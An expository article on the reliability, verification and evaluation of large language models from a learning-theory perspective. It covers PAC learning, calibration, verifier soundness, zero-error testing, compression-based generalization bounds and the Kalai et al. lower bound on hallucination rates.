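# Reliability, verification and evaluation of large language models from a learning-theoretic perspective

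## What a guarantee about a language model's answers says

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a learner can infer from a finite number of examples, and with what certainty. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to respond to prompts, such as questions or instructions. Researchers use learning theory to study how often a model's responses will be wrong (reliability), whether anyone can check a single response (verification), and how well a model's results on some prompts predict its results on others (evaluation).

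Most of what people know about the reliability of current models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Theory has had little influence on benchmarks. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), the organisers' statement for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, argues that benchmarks measure performance without guaranteeing what a model can do or when it will do it. It calls theoretical work on generalization and the effects of scale "often disconnected from real-world benchmarking". Some groups are trying to connect theory and benchmarking. *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), a report from Kitware, which employs one of the workshop's organisers, describes a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some teams in the programme develop theories that predict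 model outputs with formal guarantees, and Kitware tests those predictions on full-scale models.

### Prompts, responses and errors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response and then draws one, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, and all of them were wrong.

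In mathematical terms the model is a conditional distribution, p̂(r | c), which is the probability of response r given prompt c. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, divide the plausible responses to each prompt into a set of valid responses, V(c), and a set of errors, E(c). Prompts come from a distribution μ, which gives each prompt its share of the total. The error rate is then

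err = Σ μ(c) · p̂(r | c), summed over every prompt c and every response r in E(c).

The error rate is the chance that a prompt drawn from the distribution μ receives a response outside its valid set, so it depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. Suppose that 90% of prompts concern well-known facts, on which a model errs 1% of the time, and 10% concern obscure ones, on which it errs 60% of the time. The error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7%. If users sent the two kinds of prompt equally often, the same model would have an error rate of about 30%.

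Errors include misspellings and miscounted letters as well as hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods. A long response with one false claim among many true ones counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues take an abstract set of errors as given because borderline cases, such as responses made of several vague claims, are hard to classify, so anyone who runs a real test has to decide which responses belong in the set.

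An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". In this framework, abstentions are valid responses. A question about a birthday, with a fixed date format, has one correct answer, 364 errors and the abstention. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has an error rate of zero, so a reported error rate means little without the abstention rate.

### Learning from a finite sample

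Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the founding definition of learning a yes/no rule from examples. For an adjustable number h, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, find a rule that gives no false positives and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases, whatever their distribution. The learner's running time may grow only polynomially with h. Valiant used h in both bounds for simplicity, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

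Later work has two parameters, ε and δ. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses a version in which the learner receives m examples drawn independently from a distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it returns must disagree with the true rule on at most a fraction ε of new cases from P. This must hold for every P and for every true rule in the class under study. The returned rule is "probably" (1 − δ) "approximately" (ε) correct, hence the name PAC learning. The parameter δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, while ε is the error that may remain even when the sample is representative. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given ε and δ.

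Their first example is a man of "medium build", which they define as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of weight against height this is a rectangle. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, so it can err only in the gap between its own rectangle and the true one. We can mark off four strips along the inside edges of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one example, the gap has a probability of at most ε. After m examples, a given strip is empty with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so the chance that any of the four is empty is at most four times that. This chance falls below δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For ε and δ both equal to 0.05, 351 men are enough.

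The argument depends on the shape of rectangles. For other classes of rules, Blumer and colleagues use a measure of flexibility called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule labels the points inside some interval of a line "yes" and the points outside it "no". An interval can contain both of two points, either one, or neither, so these rules can produce all four labellings. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, and for upright rectangles it is 4.

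Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The learner can then output any rule from the class that fits the sample, provided the sample size is at least the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). For the rectangles, with ε and δ at 0.05, this formula gives 5,135 examples, nearly fifteen times as many as the direct argument gives. A bound that covers every class and every distribution can be correct and still far exceed the number of examples a particular problem requires.

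### Calibration, exchangeability and verifiers

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues explain it with Dawid's standard for weather forecasters, under which it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. One who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning can meet the standard, and a language model that gives every text the same probability satisfies the weak form of calibration in Kalai and colleagues' theorem without any knowledge of the language.

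Exchangeability is the assumption that the joint distribution of past and new cases does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. So do cards from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. A year of user prompts probably does not, since people ask about different things in December than in January. Conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to decide which answers to keep, requires exchangeability but not independence.

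A verifier is a procedure, programmed or learned, that accepts or rejects an output. It is sound if it rejects incorrect outputs and complete if it accepts correct ones. Neither property is much use alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) define both properties for interactive proofs in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. In these proofs, the verifier sends a series of queries to a "prover" before it decides. Completeness requires that some honest prover can get the correct answer accepted with certainty on every input. Soundness requires that no prover, however powerful, can get an incorrect answer accepted on any input with a probability above a small number s.

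These definitions assume that the verifier carries out every check exactly as written, which people and language models do not do. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject a good argument (a completeness error) or miss a flaw (a soundness error). The paper therefore does not claim formal soundness, and instead measures how well the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

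### The four parts of a guarantee

Each of these results is a guarantee that specifies a property, the inputs it covers, the probability with which it holds, and the assumptions behind it. The claim "This model is 99% accurate" gives the property but not the inputs, probability, or assumptions.

| Guarantee | Property | Inputs covered | Probability | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | The learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of cases | New cases from P, on average | At least 1 − δ, over the draw of the examples | Independent examples from P; the true rule is in the class |
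| Test of 300 prompts with no errors | The error rate is below about 1% | Prompts from μ, on average | 95% confidence, over the draw of the test prompts | Independent prompts from μ; correct marking; an unchanged model |
| Soundness of a verifier | The verifier rejects an incorrect answer | Every input and every incorrect answer | At least 1 − s, over random choices during the check | An exact definition of a correct answer; a verifier that runs as specified |

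The guarantees differ most in the column on inputs. An average-case guarantee bounds the error rate over inputs from a stated distribution, and it gives no information about any one input. A per-input guarantee holds for every input, whatever the distribution. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and receives the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he cannot infer from that score whether this 42 is right. He could check it with a sound verifier, because the verifier's guarantee does not depend on how typical the question is.

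Even with a verifier, the guarantee about the model itself is average-case. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, for an input drawn from μ, the probability that it produces an answer and gets the verifier to accept it is at least β. Such a model may fail the check more often on unfamiliar questions, which wastes time, but the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect answer is still at most s. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the same distinction to classify earlier work, separating guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover from those that limit only the average error over a distribution of tasks.

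The bound s limits the chance that the verifier accepts an incorrect answer, which is easily confused with the chance that an accepted answer is incorrect. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 hard questions wrong, s is 1%, and the verifier accepts all 100 correct answers. The verifier may also accept about 9 incorrect answers, in which case roughly 8% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Per-input guarantees also take a lot of work, because someone has to define correctness exactly, write a verifier for the task and prove the verifier sound. Amit and colleagues ran their experiments on a simple arithmetic task. For many of the questions people ask a chatbot, nobody has such a verifier, so the only evidence available is average-case.

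### A test with no errors

The simplest evidence of this kind is a test without failures. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts independently from μ, gives each one to the model once, and finds no errors. If the model's error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 0.05 for p = 1%. A model with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test at most about 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

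If a model answers n prompts without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 patients in which nobody had a given side effect. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 prompts without an error, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. If the model makes even one error, the formula no longer applies and the tester needs an ordinary confidence interval.

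The 95% describes the testing procedure, so the number of times someone runs it matters. If a developer tests twenty models that each have an error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, and reporting only that one would be misleading.

Even a properly run test does not guarantee a correct answer to any particular prompt. A model might fail only on prompts of one rare kind, but fail on all of them. If that kind makes up 0.5% of μ, the model has about a 22% chance of passing the test. Its error rate is below 1%, so the bound holds, but a user who asks a question of the rare kind will get an error every time.

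The bound also doesn't carry over to a different mix of prompts. If another group of users sends the rare kind half the time, their error rate will be 50%. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the distribution used to establish a guarantee and the one where people rely on it. An updated model raises a similar problem, because the 300 results concern one distribution of responses, p̂, and a new version of the model is a new p̂. The new version may well be better, but the old test gives no bound on how much worse it could be.

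Finally, the answer key may be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a grader which looks for exact matches will fail a valid answer missing from its list of accepted ones, which makes the model look worse than it is. Passing a wrong answer is more serious here, because it can give a perfect score to a model that makes errors. Four of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 use language models for grading, and these may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. When a medical trial records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* asks how thoroughly the trial looked for them, and the same question applies to a grader. If the grader catches only half of all errors, 300 clean results support a bound of about 2% instead of 1%. If the answer key contains the same misconception as the model, the grader will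 catch none of the resulting errors, however many prompts the tester adds.

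## Generalization bounds: from training data to new text

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10 bits. Training lowers the average loss on the training text. The average loss can be higher on new text from the same source, and the difference is called the generalization gap. A generalization bound is an upper limit on this gap that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training text.

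Generalization bounds are usually compared with the loss from random guessing. A model that gives each of V tokens the same probability has a loss of log₂ V, which is about 15.6 bits for the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Researchers call a bound above that figure vacuous, because a model could satisfy it and still do worse than guessing.

### Why counting parameters fails

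The simplest bound counts the models that training could have produced. Suppose there are |H| of them, the loss lies in a range of width Δ, and the training set consists of n independent documents. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most

Δ · √((ln |H| + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so even a much larger set raises it only slightly. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that making the set a million times larger adds only about 20 bits. Neural networks, however, have so many possible settings that even the logarithm is too large. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and with 10 million training documents the formula bounds the gap at nearly 24 times the loss range. This bound is uninformative, because the gap can never exceed the range itself.

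The VC dimension fails for a related reason. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) recounts that networks with more parameters than training examples can fit random labels, yet generalize well when the labels are real. Any measure of everything a network could fit, such as the VC dimension, has the same value in both cases, so a useful bound has to depend on the particular model that training found.

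### The compression bound

The compression bound, also called the Occam bound, gives every possible model h a weight P(h) before anyone looks at the data. The weights sum to at most 1. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) derives the bound in three steps.

1. Fix one model h. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average loss on n independent documents falls below its true expected loss by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²).
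2. Give each model its own margin t(h), chosen so that this chance equals P(h) · δ. The solution is t(h) = Δ · √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).
3. Add up the chances. The probability that any model exceeds its margin is at most the sum of all the P(h) · δ, which is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the margins therefore hold at once, including the margin of the model that training selects, whatever the training method. Equal weights give the counting formula again, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. The improvement comes from unequal weights. Lotfi and colleagues halve the weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute that length, but any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit on it. For a file of C bits, ln 1/P(h) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

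For a model that compresses to 1 megabyte (8 million bits) and is trained on 10 million independent documents, C ln 2 is about 5.5 million and the other terms are negligible. The gap is therefore at most √(5.5 million / 20 million), or about 0.53 of the loss range. Halving this bound would require a compressed model a quarter of the size or four times as many documents.

The loss, −log₂ p, has no upper limit as p approaches zero, so Lotfi and colleagues limit it by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing. If guessing makes up 10% of the mixture and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the loss range is about 18.8 bits, and the 1-megabyte model has a gap of at most 9.9 bits. The bound beats random guessing only if the model's training loss is below about 5.7 bits.

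### From documents to tokens

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces computable compression bounds back to work from 2018 and 2019. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first such bound for a language model in 2023, using documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters by adjusting only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expanded into changes to all the weights. The projection and the random starting weights added no bits to the model's compressed size because both were fixed in advance. The bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. Four larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10.

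The guarantee covered a model that compression had made too poor for practical use. The compressed model's loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same architecture with ordinary training had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits.

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, but tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) use martingales instead in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. For each token, they subtract the actual loss from the expected loss given all the preceding tokens. This difference is zero on average whatever the preceding tokens are, so the running total of the differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds this total in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality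 bounds a sum of independent terms. The other two steps of the proof stay the same, and n now counts tokens.

The 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber dataset are enough to give an informative bound even for a model that takes up gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, the penalty for model size is about 0.06 of the loss range for 7 billion parameters and about 0.20 for 70 billion. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the bounds were 4.28, 4.51 and 6.39 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for guessing. These publicly available models write good text, and they were trained in the ordinary way and compressed only afterwards.

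The resulting guarantee is narrower. It covers new next tokens that follow the contexts in the sampled text, but not new contexts, and a user's prompt is nearly always a new context. The 2024 paper defends the bound by reporting that an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That correlation was calculated from four sizes of GPT-2, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well across so few models from one family. The bounds themselves rank the GPT-2 models in the wrong order, with 7.61 bits for the smallest and 10.47 for one six times as large.

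*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) also counts tokens, and its bound does extend to new contexts. However, it assumes that text is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state, and it bounds the average gap over possible training sets rather than the gap of one trained model.

### Larger models and shorter codes

The LLaMA bounds were worse for larger models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. It uses the Pythia models, which have public training data and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but excludes the largest because it failed to compress properly.

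Finzi and colleagues use an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Let K be the compressed size of the model in bits, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. The 2024 bound grows with √K, while the largest term in the new bound is K · ln V, which is much smaller when K is small. With 3 bits per parameter, K is about 1/9. When loss is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), ln V is about 11, so the largest term is about 1.2, where the older formula would give at least 2.6. The terms for loss variation, smoothing and compression error raise the bound on the gap to about 1.8 nats per token. Since the training loss is around 2 nats, the bound on the loss for new tokens is about 3.8, well below the 11 of random guessing.

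If the number of bits per parameter is fixed, K stays the same as compute-optimal models grow, but the loss variation and the compression error both shrink, so the bound improves. Finzi and colleagues also estimated from the training curve that the information in a model grows only with about the square root of its parameter count, which would make K fall as well.

That estimate did not come with a file from which anyone could rebuild the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call the method behind it non-rigorous and replace it with a code that does allow this. A "student" model generates candidate batches of text, a stronger "teacher" model accepts one of them, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the file only has to record which one the teacher accepted. This takes few bits when the two models make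 similar predictions. The code needs about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models, which would cut the largest term in the 2025 formula to about 0.4 nats. It gives the tightest bounds so far for such models with billions of parameters, and the bounds improve with scale. They apply only to the student and do not cover the teacher, which learned from real text.

### Token loss and factual error

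Even a gap of zero would not limit the error rate defined earlier, because a model can have a low average loss and still predict any one rare kind of fact badly. Suppose one token in 100,000 completes somebody's birthday. A model that assigns probability 1 to every correct birthday has no loss on those tokens, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates loses 8.5 bits on each. Their average losses differ by less than 0.0001 bits per token, while the 1.8-nat gap is about 2.6 bits, some 30,000 times as large. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) reaches a similar result with toy models, in which structure learned on rare inputs adds proportionally little to expected generalization.

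Compression makes this worse because it removes isolated facts first. In the 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on two kinds of number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random, then stored the weights with less and less precision. The models lost the random sequences much faster. A birthday resembles a random sequence because no pattern predicts it. A compressed model with a good bound may therefore have lost facts that the original model could reproduce.

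The loss also measures agreement with text, whether or not the text is true. If most pages repeat a misconception, a model lowers its loss by repeating it too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracked models during training and found that they switched suddenly back and forth between picking what is true and picking what only sounds true. Some intermediate versions generalized better on the paper's tests than the final version.

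Most people use models that have had further training as assistants. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 have looser bounds than the originals. This shows only that they are worse at predicting the next token of the dataset, which their developers were no longer training them to do. It doesn't show that they answer questions less reliably.

### Bounds on correct answers

The compression argument works for any loss with a limited range, including a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply it to models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer. They start from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and compress only the change the new training makes to it. To handle the randomness in a model's answers, they draw the random numbers separately, so that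 the prompt, the random numbers and the model together determine the answer.

For mathematics, the change takes up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 training problems, the compression penalty is about 8 percentage points. Random variation in the answers and measuring accuracy on only 4,096 problems raise the total penalty to about 11 points. For database queries, with 2.5 million training tasks, the total penalty is about 6 points. Across four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

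*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) does the same for models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. In one configuration, encoding the change to an 8-billion-parameter model takes only 80 bits. With 10,000 labelled examples, the formula above would give a penalty of about 6 percentage points.

These are average-case guarantees on a real error rate, and they do not hold under distribution shift. Both proofs also require the original model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. This is doubtful for some of Zhu and colleagues' data, because their general-knowledge set includes MMLU and ARC, public benchmarks several years older than Qwen3.5. If the model had trained on those questions, the proof would not apply to the result.

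An ordinary test on held-out data usually gives a tighter bound. If Zhu and colleagues had set aside 4,096 of their mathematics problems before training, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of about 2 points instead of 11, without any compression. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be too scarce to set aside, and that a held-out test reveals little about which properties of a model make it generalize.

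The second reply is the better defence of this line of work. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that compression bounds suit very large models because the bounds depend on which models are likely, not on how many are possible. Compression bounds can also show where generalization comes from. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to recognize duplicate questions. The error bound was 35% when the model was pretrained on general text and 72% when it started from random weights, compared with 50% error from guessing. The pretrained model had less left to learn, so a small change was enough. The explanation is still incomplete. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their information estimate gives evidence that large models are simple but does not explain why.

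## Why a well-fitted language model still makes errors

The previous section gave upper bounds on a model's loss, whereas Kalai and colleagues (preprint September 2025; *Nature* 2026) prove a lower bound on its error rate. The bound applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, and it holds even if the training text contains no false statements. The proof converts the question of how often a model produces errors into the question of how well it can tell valid texts from errors, a classification problem that learning theorists have studied for decades.

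No positive lower bound on the error rate can hold for every language model, because some models never make errors. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that only reproduces true documents from its training set. Both predict text poorly. The second, for instance, assigns probability zero to every true text outside its training set. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of true text would also make no errors, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. The lower bound therefore matters for models that predict well after training on a finite sample.

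### The Is-It-Valid problem

The analysis starts with the case without prompts. The plausible texts divide into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and the model gives each text x a probability p̂(x). The training text comes from a distribution p that produces only valid texts. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier must determine whether a text is valid or an error. The text is drawn from p with probability 1/2 and otherwise uniformly from E.

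Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that it labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ is the difference between the total probability of all texts above the threshold under the model and their total probability under p.

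The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately.

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. The coin-toss procedure produces any given error with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model writes each of these errors with a probability above 1/|E|. They therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model finds unlikely. Because p contains only valid texts and the coin selects p half the time, twice their share of err_iiv equals the total probability that p gives to everything below the threshold. The model's own total there differs from this by δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's total can belong to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each. The rest belongs to errors.

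Adding the two parts gives the bound. With prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The threshold also uses that smallest number.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of people who do not appear in the training data, and the text being modelled always answers such questions with a date. As before, each question has 364 errors and two valid responses, counting the abstention. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error, misses all the valid cases and has an err_iiv of one half. No response has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

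### Why training keeps δ small

δ measures a weak kind of miscalibration, because it compares only two totals at a single threshold. Dawid's standard for weather forecasters, by contrast, applies to every forecast value.

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average loss from the previous section, here taken over whole texts from p. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for each text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s has absolute value δ at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. For example, if the model gives 30% of its probability to texts above the threshold and p gives them 40%, correcting the mismatch would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats per text.

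This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the correction and that training finds it, which is less certain when the gain is so small. The usual evidence is indirect. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows the same GPT-4 results but notes that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the kind its theorem requires. A developer could estimate δ directly by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own texts above it.

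### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala gave an earlier version of this theory, without prompts or abstentions. It concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from patterns, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn such a fact only if it appears in the training data, so the model's errors depend on how many of these facts the data leaves out.

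The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source is absent from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the training data alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. If we set aside one training example at random, its fact is new relative to the remaining examples exactly when it appears once in the full set. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that a fresh example contains a new fact. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and Kalai and colleagues use a version that does not count abstentions as facts, which they call the singleton rate, sr.

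The remaining step connects unseen facts to the Is-It-Valid problem. For a person whose birthday is missing from the data, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the right date, so we can imagine that somebody picks this date at random after training. If the classifier labels a fraction q of the dates valid, it rejects the right date with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong one with probability q. Valid cases and errors are equally common, so the classifier is wrong half the time whatever q is. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about the missing mass, which is close to sr. For N training examples, with probability at least 99%,

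err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The term with √N covers the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

For birthdays, |E| is 364. Take a singleton rate of 20%, which is an illustration and not a measurement, and a model with δ = 0:

- for N = 1 million, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 8%;
- for N = 100 million, it is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%.

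The bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, below roughly 330,000 examples, but it is nearly the best possible for a large training set. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every date in the data and abstains at the same rate as the text. When it answers a question about an unseen person, it picks a date at random. This model has a δ of zero, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

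The same model shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove these errors. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as "I don't know" appears in the text. Such text still gives dates for some people missing from the model's training data, so the model guesses dates as often as the text gives them.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound assumes that facts are arbitrary, in the strict sense that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They point out that people who eat the same lunch every day violate this assumption. A model that learns such habits can make fewer errors than the bound implies. Errors in the training text and multiple ways of writing the same fact would probably raise the error rate.

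### Errors on facts that appear often

A low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate, because a model may be unable to represent what its training text contains. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues ask such a model to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model gives "her mind" the same probability q each time. It errs with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, so its average error rate is one half, however much text it is trained on.

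Letter counting is a more recent example. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), not as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, their answers differ because they compute them differently.

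Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. A paper's title usually appears on personal pages, in publication indexes and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate for titles should be low, which makes the bound uninformative. Yet fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

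Both papers suggest that invented references result from limitations of the models. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity, since the parameters have to store much more than titles, and the *Nature* paper notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database built from the same text. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it by measuring how well a real model could separate true titles from false ones. The theory is consistent with invented references but does not predict them. It also suggests a remedy, because a model that looks titles up in such a database would not need to store them in its parameters.

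Kalai and colleagues list three further causes of errors: problems that require too much computation, such as breaking a cipher; prompts unlike the training text; and falsehoods in that text.

### A test with controlled repetition

The singleton rate of the web is hard to vary, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built datasets in which they could set it. They drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts appeared very often and most appeared rarely. They varied the singleton rate, or monofact rate, by changing the shape of the distribution.

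Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The training data consisted of 10,000 film records from IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase agrees with the theory, but it is only about half of what the monofact rate alone would give. Miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate, which may account for the difference because the bound subtracts miscalibration. They did not try to fit the formula exactly, because the coefficients varied with the model and the data.

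They then changed the calibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training records (312 of 5,000) made the bigram models overconfident about them and in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

The same method had mixed results on larger models fine-tuned on synthetic biographies. Google's T5-Small trained on data with a monofact rate of about 28%, and repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages made little difference to any of the models.

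These rates come from free generation, where the prompt does not specify a subject. A model can lower its rate by writing repeatedly about people whose facts it has learned well, but this does not help a user who asks about a particular person. Miao and Kearns also warn that upweighted facts may crowd out others. When they prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy levelled off after the intervention but kept improving with ordinary training.

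The experiments support the link between rare facts, calibration and error in small, older models with tidy data, but they don't establish how strong that link is in a model trained on the web. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in 2026, so it is not a fully independent check.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* warns against reading its result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Its lower bound on the error rate subtracts miscalibration (δ), so a model can avoid the errors the bound would otherwise require by departing from the distribution of its training text. In the birthday example, where the text always gives a date, a model that always abstains has a δ of 1. The bound is then negative, and the model makes no errors.

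However, miscalibration alone doesn't prevent errors. A model that confidently picks a random date for each unseen person also has a δ close to 1, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Training a model further as an assistant changes the distribution of its responses, so the bound does not transfer to most deployed systems. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", which here means only that their responses should not mimic the training text. A model that declines to give a date where web text would include one could still judge its own confidence well. They also report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and attribute much of what remains to tests that reward guessing.

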